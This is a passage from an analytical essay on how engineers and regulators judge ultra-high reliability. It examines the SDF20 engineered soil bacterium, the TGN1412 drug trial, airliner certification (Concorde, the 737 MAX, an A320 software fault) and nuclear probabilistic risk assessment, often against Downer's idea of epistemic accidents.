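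Within weeks, Walter, Berridge and Tribe, three scientists from New Zealand and Australia, pointed out in *Evidence in Rebuttal* that the paper Ingham had cited did not exist. Ingham then cited the 1999 study instead, which covered one variety of wheat in one sandy soil. The rebuttal came from the Life Sciences Network, which Beston (2001), in *GE parties fight to finish*, describes as an umbrella group of industry and scientists who supported genetic engineering. This affiliation is a reason to check the rebuttal's arguments, which vary in quality.

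The strongest objection concerns alcohol. The published study measured about 20 micrograms per millilitre, or roughly 20 parts per million. Ingham gives a similar figure, 17 parts per million, and says alcohol is toxic to roots at about one part per million. Walter and colleagues cite a scientific review that puts the toxic level at 10 milligrams per millilitre, 10,000 times higher. By that figure, SDF20 made about one five-hundredth of the alcohol needed to affect plant growth. The concentration right beside the roots may have been higher, but that would have to be measured. The wheat died, but the experiment did not show that alcohol killed it.

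The critics also noted that natural strains of the same species make alcohol, apparently without harming plants. GS Yuasa similarly used the service record of other batteries to support its battery for the 787, but here the natural strains share the property that was supposed to do the damage. Their record is a good argument against a worldwide catastrophe, but a weaker one against damage to a field that a farmer has just covered with the engineered strain.

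Their complaint that the study lacked a comparison with natural *Klebsiella* is only partly fair. They suggested that the sheer number of added bacteria might have harmed the wheat, but the same number of SDF15 did not kill it. Testing a natural strain would instead have shown whether SDF20 was any worse for wheat than bacteria already living in soil.

SDF20 started at about 100 million bacteria per gram of soil and fell about a million-fold in eight weeks. The critics estimated that it would have disappeared by about week 20. The decline is strong evidence against worldwide spread, at least from soil of that kind. But the plants were wilting when only about a hundred bacteria per gram were left, so a shrinking population can still leave damage behind, and every new load of sludge would have brought more bacteria.

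Ingham and the Green Party corrected their evidence. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website strongly in favour of genetic engineering, quotes both corrections. Ingham withdrew the claim that SDF20 had approval for field trials and was about to be released. She called the destruction of land plants an extrapolation from laboratory evidence and "one possible scenario". She did not withdraw the experiment, and in her letter to Krebs she still said that the strain posed a clear risk.

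Downer thinks the concessions were minor. He argues that scientists often go beyond their direct observations and that Ingham's fears were "far from ungrounded". In his view, even if the EPA had not approved a field trial, it could easily have done so eventually, and its routine tests would have missed the danger.

Downer is right that tests on other organisms may not reveal harm to wheat, but he treats the catastrophe as more plausible than the evidence supports. To kill the world's plants, SDF20 would have had to survive in most soils, compete with natural bacteria, spread between continents and harm thousands of plant species. The experiment tested none of this, and a few pots of sandy soil are too unrepresentative to support a conclusion of either disaster or safety.

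### Did the regulator test only sterile soil?

Downer uses SDF20 to introduce epistemic accidents. In his account, the EPA tested the strain in sterile soil, which contained none of the organisms that SDF20 would affect, so the agency could not have seen the problem. The evidence for such a test is thin. Ingham wrote that the EPA often begins its tests with sterile soil, but she was describing the agency's tests in general. When a commissioner asked about SDF20 itself, she said that testers had added it to duck food, fish food and water containing water fleas (*Daphnia*), and did not mention soil. No published record of an official test of SDF20 shows whether the EPA used sterile soil.

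By then the EPA was paying for research on living soil. In one study it funded, *Field Calibration of Soil-Core Microcosms for Evaluating Fate and Effects*, Bolton, Fredrickson and colleagues (1991) compared intact soil cores, or microcosms, with fields of winter wheat. They added a root-dwelling bacterium and followed it through two growing seasons. It survived in the soil at similar rates in both settings. But at one depth its numbers on the roots varied about a thousandfold between treatments, and some measures of soil activity were higher in the cores than in the field. Microcosms can therefore be useful guides to a field, but a single result from one is a weak basis for a precise prediction.

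Specialists also knew that engineered bacteria could disturb soil life. *Ecologically significant effects of Pseudomonas putida PPO301(pRO103)* (Doyle, Short and colleagues, 1991) describes a strain designed to break down a weedkiller. In living soil treated with the weedkiller, the strain reduced fungi below detectable levels within 18 days, while its unmodified parent had no such effect. The EPA helped fund both this study and Doyle's later work with Holmes and Ingham on SDF20. If the agency had approved SDF20 after testing it only in sterile soil, it would have ignored a risk under study in its own research programme, which hardly fits Downer's definition of an epistemic accident.

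Officials at the EPA and the Department of Agriculture told Walter and colleagues that they had no record of approving a field trial, and Ingham accepted the correction. In the letter to Krebs, Ingham still understood that release had been weeks away, but cited no document to support this. It is unclear whether anyone planned to apply for approval.

### TGN1412: six volunteers in one morning

T cells, which help direct the immune system, normally need two signals before they act, one from a receptor that recognises a foreign substance and one from CD28, a protein on the cell's surface. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that the antibody TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

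According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, mouse studies had led researchers to expect that TGN1412 would mainly increase regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. Two species of macaque received the drug without obvious severe effects. The one mild warning was that the monkeys released small amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation.

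TeGenero based its first human dose on the highest dose that had caused the monkeys no apparent harm, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Adjusting for the size difference between monkeys and people gave about 16 milligrams per kilogram, and the usual tenfold safety margin reduced this to 1.6. The company chose a still lower dose for the volunteers, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which was one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose per kilogram.

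On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412 at a London hospital, all at about the same time. They were ill within about 90 minutes. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, and all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Several organs began to fail in at least four of them. All six survived, some with permanent injuries.

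### Why the monkeys had not reacted

British regulators first checked the drug and found it pure and correctly made. CD28 then came under suspicion, because an early comparison suggested that monkey CD28 differed from human CD28 by up to 4 percent. If TGN1412 bound more weakly in monkeys, that might have explained why they stayed well.

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* refutes that explanation. Researchers sequenced the CD28 gene in 25 macaques and found that the part of the protein outside the cell was identical to the human one. The antibody attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that normally accompanies activation. A test of whether the drug attached to its target would have made macaques look like excellent stand-ins for people.

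The more important difference was in which cells carried CD28, the drug's target. After an infection, some T cells become effector memory cells, which stay in the body's tissues and respond quickly if the infection returns. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that in 2010 researchers identified these cells as the probable source of the cytokines. Human effector memory cells keep CD28 on their surface, but macaque CD4 T cells lose it as they become effector memory cells, so the drug had nothing to attach to on those cells.

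Laboratory mice were misleading for another reason. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that these animals are kept so clean that they encounter hardly any infections, and so do not develop effector memory cells. Clean housing makes results easier to compare between laboratories, but it left the mice without the cells that mattered for testing TGN1412.

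*Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's Fc region, the stem of its Y shape, which also had to attach to something before T cells would activate. If so, even a test on human cells in a dish might wrongly suggest that the antibody was safe unless the Fc region had the right thing to attach to.

Scientists had regarded macaques as close to a gold standard for this kind of test, and nobody knew in 2006 that macaque memory cells lacked the drug's target. That part of the failure fits Downer's idea of a well-founded belief that proved false. It is harder to excuse the developers for relying on that belief so heavily. Researchers knew that molecules like TGN1412 could trigger the release of inflammatory cytokines, and a review called *TGN1412* concludes that the developers had done too few studies on human cells. The danger of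 giving an untried drug to six people at once was also clear without any understanding of memory cells.

### A lower first dose, one person at a time

An inquiry chaired by Gordon Duff, a British medical scientist, recommended changes to first-in-human trials, and European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007. For high-risk drugs, developers now also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and start the trial at that dose if it is lower than the one suggested by animal safety tests.

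A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. If C is the concentration of an antibody in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of its targets, the share occupied is

C / (C + K)

For TGN1412, the London dose would have produced an initial concentration roughly ten times K, so the antibody would have occupied 10/11, or about 91 percent, of the CD28 it could reach. The dose was tiny compared with what monkeys had tolerated, but close to one that would have the maximum effect on the target. To start with 10 percent of the targets occupied, the developers would have needed a concentration C of one ninth of K, which means a dose about 90 times lower, or roughly 0.001 milligrams per kilogram.

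This method still depends on a model, because developers have to choose the right target and estimate how much of it a drug must occupy to have an effect. The guidance therefore also recommends giving the drug to one volunteer first and watching that person before treating others. If just one volunteer had received TGN1412 that day, the same wrong prediction would probably have injured one man instead of six.

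Staged exposure lets investigators gain experience with a drug without first proving that it is safe. They give one dose to a small group, then use the group's response to decide whether to raise the dose or stop. Some AI developers release models in stages for a similar reason. Waiting between volunteers also protects against harm from causes that nobody has identified.

Small groups reveal only common harms, however. If one person in ten reacts badly, the chance that none of the first six does is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. After six people have taken a drug safely, the 95 percent upper limit on the share who would react badly is still 39 percent. Larger trials reduce this uncertainty, but waiting a day cannot reveal a harm that takes a year to appear. The method also works best when the drug harms only the people who took it, because investigators can then limit the harm by withholding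 further doses.

### Releasing engineered microbes in stages

A bacterium may keep multiplying after experimenters stop adding it, so American rules require a decision before each release. According to EPA (1997), a company must apply separately for each field test it wants to run for commercial purposes with most engineered microbes. The agency normally has 60 days to review an application, but the company may not start without approval even after that time. The approval covers only the conditions it specifies. Tests of two familiar kinds of bacteria that help plants get nitrogen do not need this review if they cover no more than ten acres and meet other restrictions.

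Commercial use requires a separate notice, currently at least 90 days beforehand, according to EPA's *Filing a Biotechnology Submission under TSCA*. The agency's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 725*, list plant-growth tests and microcosm studies among the relevant data on health and environmental effects. The tests that Ingham described lacked these kinds of evidence. The rules date from 1997, so they do not show what the agency would have required for SDF20 several years earlier.

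Regulators can also accept a risk in a small trial that might matter more at larger scale. In one review, EPA was concerned that an engineered bacterium might pass genes for antibiotic resistance to microbes that cause disease. It judged the risk low for small field trials because the genes were in the bacterium's chromosome, where they were stable.

Researchers are still studying even the basic ways in which microbes persist and disperse after release, according to Caltech's *Policy Recommendations for the Regulation of Engineered Microbes for Environmental Release* (2024). Regulators therefore make cautious assumptions, which slow development. Some new products may also fall outside every agency's rules. Among other remedies, the report recommends that Congress fund sites where developers can run contained field trials.

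Edlund, Beattie and colleagues, in *Microbial inoculants for soil restoration*, propose a longer sequence of tests for microbes that farmers add to soil, most of them not genetically modified. Developers would read each strain's genome and reject strains with dangerous traits, then test the rest on plants and animals as their intended use requires. They would then run ecological tests in realistic conditions, followed by field trials within fixed boundaries. During the trials, scientists would track the strain itself, the native microbes, how the soil functions and, where the genome raised concerns, whether genes move into other species.

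The evidence supports monitoring the rest of the soil community as well as the added strain. In 86 percent of the 108 studies in one analysis, added microbes changed the mix of species already in the soil. The added microbes typically fall below 1 percent of the community within weeks, but the changes can outlast them, so the rapid decline of SDF20 would not by itself have shown that it was harmless. Added microbes can also spread beyond the plots where researchers put them, as a strain of the nitrogen-fixing bacterium *Sinorhizobium meliloti* did in one field release. It makes sense to screen out dangerous strains before the first field trial, because a team that discovers a problem outdoors may no longer be able to remove the strain.

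## Jet airliners: how service experience made up for the limits of tests

A new airliner may carry more than a hundred passengers on its first commercial flight, whereas drug developers can start with one volunteer. Regulators approve the airliner before that flight, although tests and models cannot establish ultra-high reliability. Airliners have still mostly proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted, which Downer calls the aviation paradox. He argues that regulators rely less on tests and models than their paperwork suggests, and that in practice they rely on the service record of earlier airliners, which new ones closely resemble.

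### How safe airliners are now

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board, including 241 on Air India Flight 171. A single crash can dominate a year's figures, so longer periods are more informative. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. At the latest five-year average risk, a passenger who took one random flight a day would fly for an average of about 23,000 years before dying in a crash.

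Comparing this record with the certification targets requires flight hours and the causes of accidents. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers larger jets, except Chinese and Soviet or post-Soviet models. It lists 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 and classes five as failures of a system, component or engine. The running totals of flight hours in this edition and the 2004 edition imply that these jets have flown an average of about 57 million hours a year since 2003. Five accidents in ten years would then be roughly one per 110 million hours. The British regulators' target for Concorde was one severe accident from system failures per ten million hours, so airliners seem to be doing about ten times better.

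This estimate depends on how Boeing classifies accidents. Boeing left out the crash of Air India 171, a 787, because investigators had not determined the cause, so its tables still show no 787s lost. It also classes only one of the two 737 MAX crashes as a system failure, although the same software contributed to both. Counting Air India 171 and the other MAX crash would raise the rate to about one per 80 million hours, still well within the target.

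However, the record cannot confirm the limit of one per billion hours for each failure condition. Jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. By the 3/T rule, even if a particular failure had never happened in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.5 per billion hours. That calculation also treats every jet since 1959 as the same machine. Downer's view that service data can test even the ultra-high reliability that regulators claim is true of an aircraft's systems taken together, but not of each possible catastrophic failure.

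### Why a new airliner is not entirely new

According to Downer, the FAA looks at how earlier systems have performed, checks that the proposed changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new system will be about as reliable as the old one. This method depends on service experience and on what Downer calls design stability, which means keeping design changes small enough that the old record still applies.

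Airlines accumulate experience quickly because they fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, some for 20 hours a day. Suppose every jet had a fault that caused an accident once in ten million flight hours. The world's jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so at that rate the first accident would come after about seven weeks on average.

Some of what engineers learn from service experience is new even to specialists. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, a retired certification specialist, and Graydon and three other NASA researchers, gives two examples. Engineers understood how differently hail and rain behave inside a jet engine only after an airliner lost power in both engines. They discovered that ice in fuel becomes especially sticky within a certain temperature range after another airliner landed short of the runway. The paper describes many established safety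 measures as "cumulative scar tissue" from such events.

Manufacturers preserve the value of this experience by changing their designs slowly. Downer argues that they have been refining the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. An aircraft whose body blends into its wings might burn less fuel, but the lessons from conventional airliners are often too specific to apply to it. For instance, knowing how metal cracks around one pattern of rivets may be useless for a structure without those rivets.

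Manufacturers also need to repeatedly investigate failures and correct designs and tests, which the historian Edward Constant called recursive practice. Investigators sometimes search the ocean floor for years to find wreckage. Boeing collects lessons from service in its *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when planning new airliners. McCormick and colleagues stress that manufacturers share even embarrassing details with investigators, because another crash from the same cause would hurt them all. Investigation is less thorough in some places. IATA found that only 63 percent of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 met international obligations, and in Africa only 19 percent did.

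Regulators can predict an airliner's reliability without recursive practice. Suppose an old type crashed twice in every million flights and nobody investigated why. Regulators could still predict, probably correctly, that a near-copy would crash at about the same rate. To make the new aircraft safer, engineers would have to find out what caused the crashes. If they traced half of them to one part and corrected it, the rate should fall to about one per million flights, as long as the rest of the design stayed the same. Achieving ultra-high reliability therefore requires service experience, design stability and recursive practice.

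The last two are in some tension, because every correction is also a change. Like a software repair, a correction may introduce a new fault, and the old record contains no evidence about that fault.

### Military aircraft as a proving ground

Downer explains the larger changes in airliners by pointing to military aircraft. Computerised flight controls (fly-by-wire) and composite materials such as carbon fibre save weight and therefore fuel. Airliner manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to adopt them early, but waited until air forces had used them for decades. Air forces accept more risk for better combat performance. Downer says military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, and have served as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

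McCormick and colleagues recommend a similar approach for new technology in general. For example, an operator could first fly a pilotless crop-sprayer over a field with nobody in it, where a crash would do little harm. They also note that early experience with turbine engines helped persuade regulators to let airliners fly far from suitable landing places.

Military experience exposes large mistakes better than it rules out small ones. Ten million military hours without a particular failure would support only the claim that the failure occurs less than about once in three million hours, and fighters fly and age differently from airliners. But a manufacturer that waits for military experience will learn about many faults before any passenger is exposed to them. The 787's lithium-ion batteries had no comparable service record.

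### Concorde and the meaning of one crash

Downer uses Concorde, of which only 14 entered service, as an example of an airliner that broke with the standard design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's airliners. That speed required heat-resistant alloys and a triangular wing, and the wing made the aircraft land at such a steep angle that the nose had to tilt down so the pilots could see the runway.

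On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde burst a tyre while taking off from Paris. At least one fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and two engines lost thrust. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*.

Downer argues that Concorde's single crash in 27 years was a poor record because the aircraft flew so little. He gives about 50,000 flights for Concorde and 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period, but neither figure fits Boeing's 2004 statistics. One loss at the published rate of 11.36 losses per million flights implies about 88,000 Concorde flights. Boeing's figures for the 737 imply roughly 110 million flights by the end of 2003, less than half of Downer's number. All of Boeing's jets together had made only 354 million flights.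 Downer's general point still holds, because the 737 flew more than a thousand times as often as Concorde even on the corrected figures.

Concorde had one loss in 88,000 flights, about seven times the average rate of 1.65 per million flights for all jets. But an aircraft with the average loss rate would have had about a one in seven chance of at least one loss in that many flights. The 95 percent range for Concorde's true rate runs from about one loss in 3.5 million flights, much better than average, to one in 16,000. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety, and he may be right, but one crash is not enough evidence to show it.

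Concorde's smaller failures are better evidence. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports that French investigators found 57 tyre bursts since 1976, about one in every 1,500 flights. Six bursts before the crash had damaged fuel tanks, but BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, noted that none had started a fuel fire. Experience had revealed the hazard but not how severe it could become, and the operators kept flying.

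The bureau called Concorde's service experience "particularly limited" and found that some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those on other aircraft. The Concorde that crashed had averaged about two and a half hours a flight. If that was typical, the fleet flew around 8,000 hours a year, and a fault that caused one accident in ten million hours would have taken more than a thousand years to appear.

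French and British authorities suspended Concorde's airworthiness certificates after the crash. They required linings in several fuel tanks, stronger tyres and better protection for the wiring near the wheels before the aircraft could return to service. This was recursive practice too, but each lesson took far longer to learn because there were so few aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and the judgement of similarity

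The 737 MAX looked much more like an ideal case for design stability. It was the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967, and the losses of earlier versions had become steadily rarer. In the table, "fatal loss" means an accident that killed somebody and left the aircraft beyond economic repair. The flight totals are estimates based on Boeing's counts and rates up to the end of 2025.

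| 737 version | Fatal losses | Approximate flights | Fatal losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| -100 and -200 | 51 | 59 million | 0.87 |
| -300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 77 million | 0.27 |
| -600, -700, -800 and -900 | 11 | 140 million | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 7 million | 0.27 |

The first three rows are what we would expect from Downer's account. But later versions also benefited from better pilot training, warning equipment and airports, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the aircraft.

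The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX with little extra training. It added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

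In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people, as the Flight Safety Foundation records. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds as a runaway stabiliser (a known fault in which the adjustable surface on the tail keeps moving) and would switch off the motor that moves it. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, a category for which the FAA's guidance permits one failure in 100,000 hours.

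Simulator tests seemed to support the assumption, but the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the failed sensor that could cause it. On the accident flights, the sensor's bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the pilot's control column, along with warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this.

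A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. The crashes therefore don't fit Downer's definition of an epistemic accident well, because someone at Boeing already had evidence against the assumption.

The MAX shared most of its design with older 737s, but no earlier 737 had flown with software that could keep pushing the nose down because of one bad sensor. The 737's long record therefore provided no evidence about the failure that mattered most. Evaluators have to judge similarity by whether a change creates a new way to fail, rather than by how much of the design stays the same, and they may not recognise a new way to fail when there is one. Boeing added the software partly to keep the MAX similar to its predecessors in how it handled.

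Accident counts alone would not have settled whether the MAX was more dangerous. If it had the same accident rate as the previous version, the chance of two or more fatal losses in seven million flights would be about 12 percent. But both crashes came within two years of the MAX entering service, and most of its flights came after Boeing had redesigned the software to compare both sensors. The flight recorders gave investigators much stronger evidence by showing the same fault on both aircraft.

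The FAA and Boeing also learned too slowly from the first crash to prevent the second. They reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. They still relied on the assumption about pilots that the first crash had put in doubt.

### The A320 fault of 2025

A less deadly example came on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where several injured passengers went to hospital. About a month later, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depended on, and that around 6,000 aircraft could need changes.

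Engineers had long known that radiation can alter data in a computer's memory, and aircraft computers have protections against it. This problem involved a particular flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. Airlines could reinstall the previous version in a few hours on most of the affected aircraft, though some needed new hardware. Most of the affected aircraft were flying again within days.

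The episode supports Downer's view that use reveals faults that certification misses. The usual repair also returned the aircraft to the version with the longer service record. But an update to a very familiar aircraft had introduced the weakness, so even small changes to a stable design need careful scrutiny. Airbus and regulators acted on this fault before it killed anyone, whereas Boeing and the FAA got their first clear warning about MCAS from a fatal crash.

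### Did stable designs make flying safe?

Downer's account is mainly about aircraft reliability, which is only part of what makes flying safe. Boeing lists 136 jet losses with known causes from 1994 to 2003. Investigators attributed 84 primarily to the flight crew and 19 primarily to the aircraft, so perfect aircraft would have prevented only about 14 percent of the 136 losses. The fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in 2006–2015. Better aircraft can help pilots avoid mistakes, but much of that improvement probably came from training, airports and air traffic control. Recursive practice can explain some of this, and more than design stability can, because investigators' findings change procedures as well as designs.

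Manufacturers also give new technology more credit than Downer does. On its web page *Fatal Accidents*, Airbus calls the new technologies in each generation of aircraft, together with continuous small improvements, a key reason for the falling accident rate. The A320 family fits this view. It entered service in 1988 with computerised flight controls (fly-by-wire) very unlike those of the 737s then in production, and its fatal loss rate is 0.07 per million flights. The rate for the 737-300, -400 and -500, which entered service in the same decade, is 0.27. The comparison favours the A320 because more of its flights took place in recent, safer years, but the large change in its controls did not stop it from becoming very safe. Downer can reply that air forces had already tried fly-by-wire. That reply would imply that manufacturers need experience with each new feature, but can still change the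 aircraft as a whole a great deal.

Another explanation is organisational. From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They attributed these groups' safety to habits such as constant attention to small problems, willingness to learn, and letting people on the spot act without waiting for orders. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe largely because of its design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited connections between them and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake in time.

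Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the organisations in these studies had stable technology that their members understood almost completely. The original researchers had likewise described "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". If so, the studies' findings are compatible with Downer's. Good habits may work best when the technology changes slowly enough for people to learn it.

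Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the 27-program missile experiment, offers a more direct alternative to Downer. She argues that reliability and safety are different properties, because parts can all work as specified and still cause an accident together. When the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced a signal that the software registered as a landing. The software shut down the engines, as it was designed to do on landing, and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson's approach, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify conditions that must always hold, such as keeping the engines on until touchdown, and check whether the equipment, operators and managers can together enforce them.

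This approach suits the MAX well. A sensor failed, but the software responded as designed, and the larger mistake was in how Boeing expected software and pilots to interact. Dulac and colleagues also argue that designers can limit harm without predicting every cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing how the ship might sink. Downer's claim that ultra-reliable design depends on experience leaves little room for this kind of protection.

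But designers still have to know which conditions are dangerous. McCormick and colleagues point out that any hazard analysis, including one based on Leveson's methods, works by asking what might go wrong, and analysts cannot list a hazard they cannot conceive of. They could not have used such a method to find the sticky range of ice in fuel before anyone knew it existed. Systematic analysis can make better use of what engineers know, and might well have caught the problem with MCAS, but it cannot replace experience in revealing hazards that nobody has yet encountered.

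Researchers also disagree about what counts as a stable design. Downer cites a 2016 study of the 787 by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical. He replies that the engineers' opinion mostly shows how conservative the industry is, since air forces had used composites for decades. This dismisses their opinion too quickly, because experience with composites in a fighter does not automatically apply to the fuselage of a large airliner. The people who had to make the change were also well placed to judge how new it was.

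Without a standard they can apply in advance, people may be tempted to call a design stable because it proved safe. Charles Perrow admitted a similar weakness in his theory of normal accidents: he might have judged how complex some industries were partly by how often they had accidents. Before either aircraft entered service, most people would have called the 737 MAX a smaller change than the 787. Yet the MAX had two fatal crashes in its first two years, and the 787 flew for more than thirteen years before its first.

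## Nuclear reactors: risk models with little experience to check them

The world's 400 or so power reactors would together run for about 3.5 million hours a year even if they never stopped. That is less than a twentieth of the time that jets spend flying, and reactors differ from one another far more than airliners do. Regulators therefore have much less service experience to judge a reactor by, and they rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, a model in which analysts list the ways an accident could begin, estimate the chance that each safeguard fails, and add up the results.

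Nuclear safety analysts worry most about a core melt. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive fragments inside it are still decaying. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel eventually melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. Analysts express the risk per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) and often use the slightly broader term "core damage".

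### How a risk assessment works

Suppose a reactor loses grid power once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start and run the cooling pumps. Each fails one time in 50, so the probability of both failing would be 0.0004 if their failures were independent. Analysts add an allowance for shared causes, here 0.0016, which raises the probability to 0.002.

An event tree traces each path an accident could take. In an example with invented numbers, both of a reactor's generators fail. A pump driven by the reactor's steam can then keep the core cool for several hours, but it fails one time in 20. If the pump works, the crew has those hours to restore power and fails one time in 20. If the pump fails, the crew has perhaps an hour and fails half the time.

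| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.998 | 1 in 20 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 1 in 11,000 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 1 in 211,000 | Damaged |
| Generators and pump fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 1 in 400,000 | Safe |
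| Generators and pump fail, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 1 in 400,000 | Damaged |

The two damaging paths add up to about one core damage accident in 138,000 reactor-years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for many other starting faults, such as broken pipes, and adds the totals. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, analysts use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the valve faults, pump faults and human mistakes that could cause it.

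### The Reactor Safety Study

At first, American officials had little more than expert opinion for judging how likely a severe reactor accident was. A 1957 government study estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

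In 1972 the commission appointed Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper calculation of the risk of reactor accidents. Sixty people worked on it over three years. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over as regulator. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years for American water-cooled reactors. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a core melt would be one in 200 each year. The yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterward would be one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

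Rasmussen's team knew that earlier reliability calculations had tended to give failure rates too low to match common experience. They also conceded that nobody could prove the team had considered every important accident, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the result much.

Their treatment of earthquakes shows how much they had to rely on judgement. They put the chance that a safety system would fail in the largest earthquake it was designed for at one in 1,000. A core melt would generally require two systems to fail. If the failures were independent, the chance would be one in a million, and if they always occurred together, one in 1,000. The team had no data to choose between these figures, so they took the geometric mean:

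√(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

They gave this an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way, which covers everything from complete independence to complete dependence.

In 1977 the NRC asked a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain its margins of error were too narrow. The study made reactors look too safe by dealing inadequately with common-cause failures, and too dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

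The panel still thought the method was sound, and the best available where analysts had enough data. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that the rate of core melts was far below the upper limit already set by experience.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) responded with a statement. The campaign group WISE International quotes the agency as saying that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The electricity industry's reviewers were more favourable. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study was most likely twelve times too pessimistic and, at worst, less than four times too optimistic. But it also found that the error ranges were thirteen times too small, which supports the Lewis panel's main complaint.

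### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The operators had cut back the emergency cooling water because the stuck relief valve and its false indicator misled them.

The Three Mile Island accident bore out one of the most useful findings of Rasmussen's study, that small leaks, human error and transients (events that require a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk. The accident involved all three. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these factors too little weight in its research and regulation.

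The full chain of faults at Three Mile Island may have been unique, as Perrow argued, but its most dangerous part had already happened once. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the lesson did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

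The accident was weaker evidence about the core-melt rate. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so at the study's estimated rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by that point was only about one in 50. This suggests the estimate was too optimistic, though a single event can't settle it. If the study had overstated the rate twelvefold, the chance would have been about one in 600.

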